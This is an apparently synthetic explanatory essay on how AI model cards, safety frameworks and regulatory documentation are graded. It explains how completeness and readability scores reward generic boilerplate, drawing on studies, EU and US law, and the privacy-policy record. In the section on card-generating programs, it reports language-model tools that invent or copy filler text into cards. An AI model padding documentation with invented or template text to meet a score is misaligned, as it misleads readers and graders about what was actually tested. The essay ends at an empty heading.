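# Scoring AI documentation without rewarding boilerplate

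## What is scored, who scores it and what boilerplate is

AI documentation is a developer's written account of what its AI models are for, how it built and tested them, what can go wrong with them and what it does about those problems. Researchers, campaign groups and regulators grade these documents, and several laws now require companies to produce them. Companies write with the grades in mind. They can improve a grade by running more tests and reporting the results, or more easily by adding sentences that would fit any product. A careless grading scheme gives both the same credit. Readers of privacy policies and company financial reports have faced this problem for longer, and part of the evidence about it comes from those documents.

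### Four kinds of document

A *model card* is a short document that describes a model's purpose, development, test results and limits. Meta's card for Llama 3 (2024), a language model that anyone can download, lists the model's sizes, amount of training text, intended uses, scores on standard tests and estimated carbon emissions from training.

A *system card* is a developer's longer report on a released model, mostly about its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 (2023) is an early example. OpenAI had asked more than fifty outside experts to probe the model before release, and the card compares answers from an early version with those from the released one.

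A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models reach higher levels of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. Much of a framework is promises about models that do not exist yet, so a grader often has no test result to check those promises against.

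A *technical file* is the documentation that a law such as the EU AI Act requires a provider (the Act's word for a company that puts an AI model or system on the market) to keep and show to authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine headings for the files of high-risk systems, from the intended purpose to the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The contents include test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. Completed files are hard to find because authorities must keep them confidential and companies have little reason to publish them. The closest public equivalent is a blank form, the Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

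### Which laws require them

The strictest duties now in force concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results, and to give it to the authorities on request. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

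The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of that summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page template with three parts: the provider and the model, the sources of the data, and how the provider dealt with copyright reservations and illegal content. The duty to publish the summary began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. A search by Blankvoort and colleagues in January 2026 found five published summaries, none from a major provider.

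Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

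Most discussion of AI Act paperwork has centred on the technical files for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but no provider has to have one yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of this requirement to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval. It also lets small and mid-sized firms fill in a simplified form. The bodies that assess such systems must accept this form under the European Commission's *Article 11*.

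The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Providers can show compliance with the Act by signing and following the code, or by other adequate means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show that it meets the transparency and copyright requirements by other means. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework.

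In the United States, two states impose these duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

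New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework that describes "in detail" how they handle ten matters, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the internal use of their own models. Every developer of a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must also publish a transparency report with each new release. The New York State Senate's bill text lets developers put that report inside a system card or model card. Developers first published these cards voluntarily, as a courtesy to researchers. Under the act they can use them to meet a legal duty, while index-makers continue to grade the cards for their own purposes.

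### Who grades them

The best-known index built by university researchers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Blankvoort and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla wrote 242 questions for the EU training summary alone.

Safety groups concentrate on severe risks. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, rates frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers company practice more widely, with 33 indicators in six domains, and AI Lab Watch is another broad scorecard. Other organisations, including METR and the Frontier Model Forum, have compared frameworks without giving them numerical scores.

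Regulators rarely publish scores. They decide whether a document is good enough and can ask for more. They also see unpublished material. The EU's AI Office, for example, can demand a company's technical documentation, while an index can use only what is published. A company can therefore look secretive in an index but have given the AI Office full documentation, or the reverse.

Automated tools grade documents when there are too many for people to read. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a research team that analysed 32,111 pages of model documentation on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site has a tool that assesses model cards by their section titles.

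### How a graded check works

A *rubric* is the list of criteria, with points and weights, by which a grader scores a document. A *criterion* is one thing a rubric asks for; some indexes call it an indicator. The *grader*, a person or a language model, decides for each criterion whether the document meets it, or how many of the available points to give. The weight fixes how much that criterion counts. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and the grader gives *sᵢ* points out of a possible *mᵢ*, then

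total = Σ *wᵢ* × (*sᵢ* / *mᵢ*)

and if the weights add up to 100, the total is a percentage.

For example, an invented rubric for model cards has three items. Stating the intended uses has weight 20 and is worth one point. Describing the model's limits has weight 30 and is also worth one point. Reporting tests has weight 50 and is worth two points, one for the results and one for the method. A card that states the uses, describes the limits and gives results without a method scores 20 + 30 + 25 = 75 out of 100.

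Now suppose the criterion on limits is a *presence criterion*, which a document meets as soon as it mentions the topic or fills in the section. The company could meet it with this:

> The model may make mistakes. Use it with care.

Or it could meet it with this, which is invented and describes no real test:

> On scanned forms in Polish, the model misread fourteen percent of dates in our March test.

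The total is 75 either way. But the warning would not change what anyone does, while an office that processes Polish forms can act on the error rate, for example by having a clerk check every date.

To *optimise* a document against a rubric is to choose its contents by their effect on the total score. The warning takes a minute to write and earns 30 points. The Polish sentence earns the same 30 points but takes weeks, because someone has to collect the forms, read the dates by hand and count the errors. It also shows customers an unflattering number. An employee with a deadline therefore writes the warning, and doesn't have to be dishonest to do so.

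Graders may also want companies to optimise for the score. If the points for limits depended on a measured error rate, the easiest way to earn them would be to run a real test, leaving aside the separate problem of invented numbers. Stelling and colleagues count companies' reactions among the benefits of public grading, citing research suggesting that companies often respond to it, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Blankvoort and colleagues offer their questions to providers as well as enforcers, so that a company can mark its own draft first. Both teams want companies to write for the rubric, but whether the public benefits depends on what earns points.

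Even when nobody sets weights on purpose, the number of questions in each section acts as a weight and can influence where companies put their effort. Of the 242 questions for the training summary, 54 concern general information about the provider and model and 14 concern data from users. If a grader simply added up the answers, general information would count almost four times as much as user data, and a company with limited time would have reason to work on general information first. Blankvoort and colleagues reduce this problem by also assessing each section separately, so a reader who cares about user data can look at that score alone.

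### Generic text and standardised text

*Boilerplate* is text that could stand unchanged in another company's document. The word covers two properties, only one of which deserves the criticism it usually implies. *Generic text* contains no particular fact, such as a number, date, group or test. *Standardised text* uses wording that many companies share. A sentence can have either property without the other.

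| Text | Names a particular fact? | Shared wording? | Could another company print it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model may make mistakes. Use it with care." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "We build as if our own grandmothers were the first customers." (invented) | No | No | Yes |
| A legal definition of catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than fifty people killed or seriously injured | Yes | Yes | Yes |
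| "On scanned forms in Polish, the model misread fourteen percent of dates in our March test." (invented) | Yes | No | No |

Searching for repeated wording is a poor test for emptiness. It would miss the line about grandmothers, because no other company has written it, yet a customer learns nothing from it. The search would probably flag the legal definition, because many frameworks are likely to include it, but readers need that definition to understand what the company is promising to prevent.

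Generic text in safety frameworks is often a promise worded so that the company need not keep it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development. In cards, generic text is more often a caution. Some items leave hardly any room for it. New York's transparency report must give a release date and the languages the model supports, and a company cannot answer either in general terms. But the report must also state the model's intended uses, and a company could answer that with "a wide range of everyday and professional tasks".

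Ordinary standards of good documentation do not reliably catch boilerplate. Blankvoort and colleagues compiled a table of sixteen qualities from earlier work on the quality of technical documents and data. It includes accuracy, clarity, conciseness, consistency and readability, but not specificity. The warning that the model may make mistakes is accurate, clear, short and easy to read, so a grader working down the table would have to give it good marks until reaching relevancy and usefulness. Those two are the hardest to judge, and a grader in a hurry will be tempted to rush them.

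Specific text can still be false or irrelevant. A *checkable claim* is a statement about this particular model or company that an outsider with access could show to be false. The Polish sentence is a checkable claim because someone with the forms and the model could repeat the test. The legal definition is specific but is not a checkable claim, because it is about the law and would read the same whatever the company did. The warning is not specific, and it is not a checkable claim because no observation could refute "may make mistakes".

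### When shared wording is useful

Much of the law in this field deliberately pushes companies towards the same wording. New York's legislature found that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". *Article 53* lets the Commission prescribe how providers measure and calculate certain figures in their technical documentation, so that the results can be compared and verified. A rubric that took points off for every shared phrase would work against these rules.

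Common definitions are the clearest case of useful sameness. If each company defined catastrophe for itself, two companies could both promise to prevent "catastrophic risk" and mean events of very different size. Fixed templates make information easier to find, so a photographer who wants to know whether a company scraped her website can open any training summary at the same section. Comparing companies requires consistent methods above all. If one company reports misreading 14 percent of dates and another reports 9 percent, the difference means little unless both used similar forms and counted errors the same way.

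One of the six dimensions Blankvoort and colleagues score is consistency, which covers terminology, format and structure across documents as well as within them, so shared wording can raise the grade. A template can also make empty answers easier to spot, because every company uses the same labels and differs only in what it writes under them. But a company can fill in a template with generic sentences instead of facts.

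## Counting which sections are filled in

The simplest way to grade a document written to a template is to count how many parts of the template have something in them. The result is a *completeness score*, the share of expected sections or topics that a document covers:

completeness = sections with content ÷ sections expected

A grader needs a list of expected sections, a rule for finding each one in the document and a rule for deciding whether it has content. A typical list for model cards on Hugging Face has seven sections: training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to get started. A card that covers only training, uses, citation and how to get started scores 4 ÷ 7, or 57 percent. Some graders weight the sections or give partial credit for thin answers. If any text counts as content, every item on the list is a presence criterion.

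Counting filled-in sections takes little labor, because a program can do most of the counting, and it is repeatable, because two people will seldom disagree about whether a section is blank. It also holds a start-up and a large developer to the same list, and the grader needs no opinion about either. Most importantly, it reveals omissions. Someone who reads a single card may not notice that it leaves out bias, but a count over hundreds of cards makes the gap obvious.

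### What the studies counted as filled

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) applied this method to every model card on Hugging Face. In October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models, and the 32,111 that had cards received 90.5 percent of all downloads. The researchers wrote a program that sorted the cards' sections by keywords in the headings and text. For instance, it counted a passage that mentions CO2 as a section on environmental impact. It had to search the text as well because developers invent their own headings, but it could still classify only about 90 percent of the sections.

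Training sections appeared in 74.3 percent of the cards, limitations in 17.4 percent, evaluation in 15.4 percent and environmental impact in 2.0 percent. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after allowing for the type of model. Simply counting sections is useful because it shows what developers as a group prefer not to write about.

But the program counted a section as filled if it mentioned the topic. Liang and colleagues also grouped the sentences in these sections by theme, which gives some idea of what they contained. One card specifically warned that a summarising model may ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text. Another warned that its model "may not generalize well for all use cases", which is true of any model. Both cards got the same credit. Disclaimers, such as a sentence calling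 the model a demonstration only, appeared in 11.6 percent of all filled limitations sections but in 89.2 percent of those among the hundred most downloaded models. Some of these disclaimers are useful, as when a developer warns doctors not to use a model for diagnosis, but the keyword program could not separate them from the rest.

The program found 639 environmental sections, and 542 of them matched the stock text of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card. A check for copied wording would flag most of the 639. But the stock text is still useful, because the tools add an estimate of the CO2 that training each model produced.

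Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, had already judged cards by hand, using a rubric based on the nine sections of the original model card proposal. Their sample included fifty cards from Hugging Face, twenty of them from the hundred most downloaded models. They concluded that most teams that had adopted the name "model card" did not provide meaningful documentation. The cards were weakest at explaining how developers had collected data, explaining what the evaluation statistics meant and describing concrete ethical measures. This was partly because Hugging Face displayed any introductory file a developer uploaded under the label "Model Card" without checking its content or structure, so almost any file could meet the criterion of having a card.

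Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) did the most detailed hand count, in *Model Hubs and Beyond*. They took the 500 most downloaded Hugging Face models for sentiment analysis, which labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked 39 elements of each model's card against Hugging Face's template, making about 78,000 judgements in all. They marked each element as full, partial or no information, and the majority label was used. About 68 percent of the cards had no information on training data, 85 percent had none on the training procedure, 96 percent had none on bias, risks and limitations, and 99 percent had none on unsuitable uses.

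"Full" meant that the section contained everything the template asks for. If the annotator had to follow a link, or found the information under another heading, the element was only partial. One card, for example, lost credit because it named its training dataset in the general description but not under "Training Data". Unlike the keyword program, the annotators could recognise a thin answer, but they also marked down useful facts that were in the wrong place. How well they could recognise filler depended on the template's question. A developer can hardly complete "Training Hyperparameters", the numerical settings of the training run, without giving numbers, but can much more easily complete "Recommendations" with general advice.

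Kadasi and colleagues then tested the models on three public datasets to see whether those with fuller cards performed better. The link was weak, with a rank correlation between full answers and performance that never exceeded 0.23, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Full answers correlated much more strongly with download rank, at 0.62, although this could mean either that documentation attracts users or that developers of popular models take more trouble over it. Among the cards that reported a comparable score, about 88 percent gave a higher figure than the model achieved in the researchers' own tests. This doesn't prove exaggeration, because few developers had identified their test data and the researchers had to substitute similar datasets. But a results section can be complete and still report a score that is a poor guide to how the model will do elsewhere.

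Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, tried to include depth in the count. They sorted the contents of 100 Hugging Face cards into eleven categories and gave each category one of three labels. "Detailed" meant specific facts, measurements or content that a reader could act on, "mentioned only" meant high-level or superficial statements, and "absent" meant the card had nothing on the category. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Safety evaluation appeared in about 65 percent and bias in about 60 percent, but often only as a mention, which an ordinary completeness score would have counted as coverage.

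The same team also built a weighted scorecard, with items drawn partly from the EU AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Safety evaluation counts for 25 percent of the total, critical risks such as cyberattacks for 20 percent, and model details and training data for 15 percent each. The paper describes 23 items in its text but lists 36 in its table of weights. A program searches the web for public evidence on each item, and three language models assign one of the three labels by majority vote. Grading 50 models cost less than three dollars. The models lost the most points on the deception item, which covers tests of whether a model misleads its users. It is worth 4 points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available.

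Weights like these reflect a judgment about what matters, and some can look odd on inspection. Mamirov and colleagues' scheme gives one point for the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and one point for the name of the organisation that developed the model. A company could supply the name in a few seconds, while red teaming might take several weeks. The team acknowledges that companies may write for the score, but replies that a superficial statement earns less than a detailed one. This improves on counting mentions, but it works only if the extra points justify the extra effort and the three language models can recognise substance.

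Comparing completeness figures also requires checking the definitions behind them. Liang and colleagues found evaluation sections in 15 percent of cards, Kadasi and colleagues found some information about evaluation in roughly a quarter, and Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in more than 90 percent. Some of the difference comes from the date and the choice of models, but the researchers also looked for different things. A card can cover a topic without giving it a section. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in their sample, 97 of them for usage information, so a strict search for headings would wrongly mark many topics as missing.

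### Programs that write the cards

Until recently, a filled section at least suggested that somebody had spent time on it. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card was about 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. The cards may have increased downloads. Weekly downloads rose by 29 percent in one batch of sixteen models, but the other batch, which overlapped with Thanksgiving, showed no gain over similar models that the team had left alone.

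Early tools relied on people to write the documentation, while later ones generate the text. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an early tool that prompts data scientists to fill in the sections of a model card, especially those on ethics, while they work on the code. A trial with 16 participants found that it made them think more deliberately about ethical concerns.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, turned the Hugging Face guidelines into 31 questions. Their program, CardGen, finds passages in a model's research paper and code repository that bear on each question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The resulting cards were often more than 4,000 words long. The team then had people rate 50 model cards, comparing the human-written version with versions by seven language models:

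| Author of the card | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.92 | 6.66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.28 | 6.56 |
| GPT-4 | 5.99 | 6.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.24 | 4.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.50 | 1.84 |

All seven language models beat the human authors on completeness, and none beat them on accuracy. The strongest model's cards were far fuller than the human ones and almost as accurate, which looks like an excellent trade. The result for Llama 2 7B, a small model in the last row, is more worrying. Its cards were more complete than the human ones but much less accurate, so a grader who looked only at completeness would have preferred them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would surely make fewer errors, but that does not fix a score that would have ranked the inaccurate cards above the accurate ones. Liu and colleagues warn that relying heavily on such tools could make cards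 more alike and discourage authors from raising issues that the source documents do not cover.

A program can only extract what the sources contain, and many papers have nothing on limitations or ethics. The tool in *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) first searches the model's own paper and web page. If a field is still empty, it looks up the cards of similar models and has a language model write suitable text based on them. The tool treats intended uses and limitations as properties that similar models share, and ethical considerations as general information. It is not supposed to carry over facts specific to one model, such as its developer.

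The tool takes text from other models' cards because it would fit this one too, which is very close to the definition of boilerplate. Some of that text may well be true, since models built the same way often fail the same way, but nobody has observed the failures in this model. In a sample card that Zhang and colleagues print, the borrowed entries include the licence, a legal fact about one model that can't be established by its similarity to others. They mark borrowed entries with a coloured background and a label so that readers can discount them, but a completeness count would include them unless the grader had instructions to leave them out.

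The same paper proposes a more refined completeness score, the Weighted Card Completeness Index. A language model first sorts the contents of a card into fields, eight for a model card, and attaches a level of confidence to each. The index is the average over the fields:

index = (1 / number of fields) × Σ score of each field

A missing field scores 0. A field with content scores 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for low, medium, high or certain confidence. A field that does not apply to the model scores 1. Suppose a card has three missing fields, one that does not apply, one at low confidence, two at high and one certain. Its index is the average of these scores, (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1) ÷ 8, or about 0.47.

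Zhang and colleagues calculated the index for 123,013 model cards and, like the earlier studies, found very little on safety and ethics. Adding confidence makes sense when a program has to interpret messy web pages, but confidence measures how reliable the information seems, not how informative it is. A program can be entirely certain that a card contains the uninformative sentence "The model may make mistakes". The rule for fields that do not apply is fair to simple models, which should not lose points for leaving out irrelevant matters, but it also gives developers a reason to call an awkward topic irrelevant.

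The tool also uses the index to choose its sources, drawing text from popular cards whose index is in the top 10 percent. If those cards scored well because they had a fluent paragraph under every heading, their paragraphs will spread to other cards, which will then score well and may become sources themselves. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a loop, but they cite an analysis of two million Hugging Face models that found documentation quality declined as developers relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

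A tool can also leave a section blank on purpose. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, built one program that rearranges existing cards to fit a standard template and another, MCGenie, that writes new cards from a model's files, and tested both on 48 models with long, popular cards. The rearranging program was instructed to add nothing, and it mostly followed that instruction. The text it did add was concentrated in the sections that are easiest to fill with generalities. It invented or misread something under "Primary intended users" in 15 of the 48 cards and under "Ethical Considerations" in another 15. Under "Primary intended users" it tended to list groups such as researchers, developers, businesses and educators. Under "Ethical Considerations", in ten cards, it copied the template's own description of what the section should contain, which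 would earn full credit under a presence criterion.

MCGenie had permission to write "Insufficient information" wherever the files did not support an answer, and had to cite a source for everything else. A jury of language models found no errors in 26 of its 48 cards, and typically found one faulty section in each of the others. With this permission, MCGenie left the recommendations empty in 11 cards, compared with 3 of the originals, and the training datasets empty in 17, compared with 3. When Toma and colleagues took away the research papers, it left the recommendations empty in 20 of the 26 affected cards. These blanks are honest and informative for readers, but a completeness score deducts a point for each one, so a developer could raise the score by removing the permission.

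### Why presence points favour generic text

A generic sentence like the warning takes far less work to write than a specific one like the Polish error rate, yet it earns the same point. The saved work adds up over a whole card, and a language model can now produce a generic sentence for every heading at once.

Take two invented cards for software that reads scanned forms. The rubric has ten presence criteria, each worth one point.

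| Heading | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, released on 4 May. | Version 3.0, released on 12 June. |
| Intended use | For a wide range of business documents. | Reads tax forms in Polish, Czech and German. |
| Unsuitable uses | Not for unlawful purposes. | (blank) |
| Training data | Drawn from diverse, high-quality sources. | 1.2 million forms from two tax offices, 2015 to 2022. |
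| Evaluation | Read 96 percent of fields correctly on 5,000 forms. | Read 91 percent of fields correctly on 2,000 forms. |
| Limitations | The model may make mistakes. | Misread 14 percent of dates on Polish forms in March. |
| Bias | We take fairness seriously. | Misread twice as many fields when the writer was over 70. |
| Safety | We follow best practice. | (blank) |
| Environmental impact | We aim to reduce our footprint. | (blank) |
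| Updates | We update the model when appropriate. | (blank) |
| **Headings with text** | **10** | **6** |
| **Headings with a checkable claim** | **2** | **6** |

Card A scores 10 and Card B scores 6. The count correctly reflects Card B's lack of safety information, which a buyer should want to know about. Card A has no safety information either, but its score hides this. The scoring also gives both companies poor incentives. Card B's company could catch up in a few minutes by adding four sentences like Card A's. Card A's company could spend months replacing its eight generic entries with test results without raising its score.

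Developers often have the facts already, because companies test their products for their own reasons, so publishing an error rate may take no more work than typing it. This weakens the argument about hours and probably explains why specific cards exist at all. But publishing an error rate is still riskier than writing "may make mistakes", because an unflattering number can put off customers and attract lawyers.

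Two computer scientists at Cornell University have worked out the general form of the problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider an evaluator who wants someone to put effort into particular activities but can see only the results. The person being scored, whom they call the agent, has a budget *B* of effort and divides it among several actions, with *xⱼ* going to action *j*. The evaluator sees a set of features, such as marks on a test. Each feature depends on effort like this:

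*Fᵢ* = *fᵢ*(Σ *αⱼᵢ xⱼ*)

Here *αⱼᵢ* is how much a unit of action *j* contributes to feature *i*, and *fᵢ* is a function that rises with effort but with diminishing returns. The evaluator turns the features into a score, and the agent chooses the efforts that maximize it. The analysis covers only monotone scores, meaning that better features never lead to a worse score.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result depends on whether the agent can get better features by shifting effort from the intended actions to others. If it can, no monotone score can induce the intended effort, because the agent would do better under any such score by switching. If no such shift is possible, they prove that the evaluator can construct a score that induces exactly the intended effort.

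Their example is a class with a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers. If the student studies for one hour less, *c* hours of cheating would restore the test mark and *h* hours of looking up answers would restore the homework mark. If *c* + *h* is less than 1, the student can get the same marks in less time, so no grading scheme based on those marks will make studying the best choice. If *c* + *h* is at least 1, some scheme will, but it needs the right weights. When *c* and *h* are both 0.6, a grade based on the test alone favours cheating, because 0.6 hours of cheating raises the test mark as much as an hour of study. A grade that balances the two marks favours studying, because matching an hour of study on both marks takes 1.2 hours of cheating and looking up answers.

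The same arithmetic applies to a card. Suppose a 40-hour test of the form-reading software would supply text for two headings, limitations and evaluation. Twelve minutes (0.2 hours) of typing would fill both with generic sentences. For each hour of testing, *c* + *h* is then 0.2 ÷ 40, or 0.005, far below 1. So no weighting of those two headings will make the test worth running for the sake of the score.

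Kleinberg and Raghavan show that whenever any monotone score can induce the intended effort, a linear one can too. A linear score is a weighted sum of the features, like the total of an ordinary rubric. If no set of weights works, a more complex monotone formula, such as one with a bonus for cards with every section filled, won't work either, and the designer has to change what the criteria measure. If generic text earned nothing, writing it would no longer be a substitute for running the test, and the easiest remaining substitute would be to invent the result.

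The model simplifies by assuming that the agent knows the rule, responds to it perfectly and cares only about the score. Its features also rise smoothly with effort, whereas a presence criterion is either met or not. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) is closer to the case of a card. It studies pass-or-fail decisions, where agents put in enough effort to be reasonably likely to pass, which for a presence criterion means writing one sentence. It also allows for agents who do not fully understand the rule.

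Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that keeping the rubric secret is a robust solution, even though a company cannot write for a rubric it does not know. People work out the rubric by watching the decisions, and meanwhile insiders who know it have an advantage. Researchers cannot rerun a company's choices under a different rubric to see what it would have written, but they can do this with language models that they train against a rubric.

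## Scoring how easy the text is to read

A developer can put anything under a heading, so some graders would rather score the sentences. The easiest way is to use a readability formula, which a program can apply to any text without analyzing its meaning. Giles notes in *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice* that some US government agencies have required documents to meet a particular reading grade, and that Microsoft Word can calculate one. These formulas are a problem for grading AI documentation because facts tend to make sentences longer.

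### The Flesch and Fog formulas

The Flesch Reading Ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948, is perhaps the most common. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, gives it as

Flesch = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The first bracket is the average sentence length in words, and the second is the average word length in syllables. The constant 206.835 places most texts between 0 and 100, and a higher score means an easier text. Each extra word per sentence lowers the score by about one point, and an extra syllable in every tenth word lowers it by about eight and a half. Scores above 60 count as plain English, while a text below 30 is best suited to university graduates. Flesch's numbers come from reading tests, and the score indicates what level of reader could answer 75 percent of the questions about a text.

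Accounting researchers mostly use the Gunning Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (words ÷ sentences + 100 × complex words ÷ words)

A complex word has three or more syllables, although Gunning's full rules exempt proper names, familiar jargon and compounds. The factor of 0.4 converts the sum into years of schooling, so a lower score means an easier text. *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (Li, 2006) gives the usual scale, on which a score of 12 to 14 is ideal, 8 to 10 is childish and 18 or more is unreadable.

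The table applies both formulas to the warning and the Polish error rate, and to two rewrites of the error rate.

| Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Flesch | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model may make mistakes. Use it with care." | 9 | 2 | 11 | 99 | 1.8 |
| "On scanned forms in Polish, the model misread fourteen percent of dates in our March test." | 16 | 1 | 21 | 80 | 6.4 |
| The same, with "some" in place of "fourteen percent of" | 14 | 1 | 17 | 90 | 5.6 |
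| "We tested the model in March. We used scanned forms in Polish. It misread fourteen percent of dates." | 18 | 3 | 24 | 88 | 2.4 |

Both formulas give the warning the better score, though it tells the reader nothing. The two sentences differ by 19 Flesch points. About 12 come from sentence length and the rest from longer words such as "Polish", "misread", "fourteen" and "percent", which give most of the useful information. A developer who replaces the error rate with "some" gains ten points. Splitting the original sentence into three gains eight and keeps the number, but the result still scores worse than the warning.

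A nine-word text is too short to grade by formula. SMOG, a related formula that counts words of three or more syllables, is statistically invalid for texts under 30 sentences. But a whole card's score averages over many sentences like these, and every test condition, date or group a developer adds makes a sentence longer.

### Privacy policies and the demand for plain language

Privacy policies offer the longest record of what happens when the law requires companies to write readable documents. Wagner collected 56,416 different policies, dating from 1996 to 2021, from archived copies of popular websites. The average Flesch score fell from 37 in 2001 to 34 in 2011 and 31 in 2021, about the level of an academic article. The average length grew from 1,146 words in 2000 to 4,191 in March 2021, which takes 17 minutes to read.

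*Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), based on a dataset of about a million documents, used a different formula and also found that policies became harder to read. The median policy's reading level rose from a US school grade of 11.9 in 2000 to 13.2 in 2019, roughly from the end of high school to the first year of college. Its median length rose from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019. These policies are much shorter than Wagner's, partly because Wagner's come mostly from highly ranked sites, which tend to have longer policies.

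The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to explain a great deal about their use of personal data, and to do so in clear and plain language. Wagner found that privacy policies that mention the GDPR grew by an average of 928 words between March and June 2018. Other policies grew by 159 words, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Average sentence length usually grew by about 0.2 words a year, but it grew by 0.7 in the year of the GDPR. Between March 2018 and June 2020, a period that also covers California's privacy law, the SMOG grade rose by 0.2, or about two months of schooling.

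Two months of schooling is a tiny change, and Wagner notes that some other studies found an improvement after the GDPR. So it seems that the demand for plain language left sentences about as hard as before, while the demand for more information made the documents much longer. Some of the extra words were useful. Mentions of rights such as erasure, rectification and data portability rose by 10 to 20 percent in mid-2018, and people who want a company to delete their data benefit from knowing that they can ask. But "rectification" and "portability" have five syllables each, so telling users about these rights lowered a company's Flesch score.

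Wagner also counted words that make a statement less clear, such as "significant", "mainly" and "acceptable". By 2021, 72 percent of the sentences in policies contained at least one. This count is more useful for finding boilerplate than the Flesch score, which treats "mainly" and "Polish" the same because both have two syllables.

Several US laws set a minimum readability score instead of only asking for plain language. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45 on the Flesch scale. *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982) cites a 1979 survey of states that required clear writing in consumer regulations. The survey found that two thirds of those states had specified a score on a readability formula. At about the same time, the US military was including such scores in its specifications for technical manuals.

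Most privacy policies would fail Florida's test. Only 6.7 percent of the 2021 policies in Wagner's collection scored above 45. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) reports an average of 39.83 for website policies and 35.48 for those of 25 prominent companies that collect data through other people's sites. Wagner's figure for policies from the same year is 32.2, and the gap may come partly from the software. Programs that use the same formula count syllables and sentences slightly differently, and Wagner found that this can change scores significantly. A law that sets a threshold of 45 therefore also needs to specify which program calculates the score.

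A company could also pass without making its policy any clearer. Suppose a policy scores 31 and its sentences average 27 words, close to the mean in Wagner's data. If the company cut its sentences to an average of 13 words and kept the same vocabulary, the score would rise by 14 points, to 45. A language model could do this in seconds. Readers might not understand the new version any better, and researchers were testing whether such changes help long before model cards existed.

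### Whether a better score helps the reader

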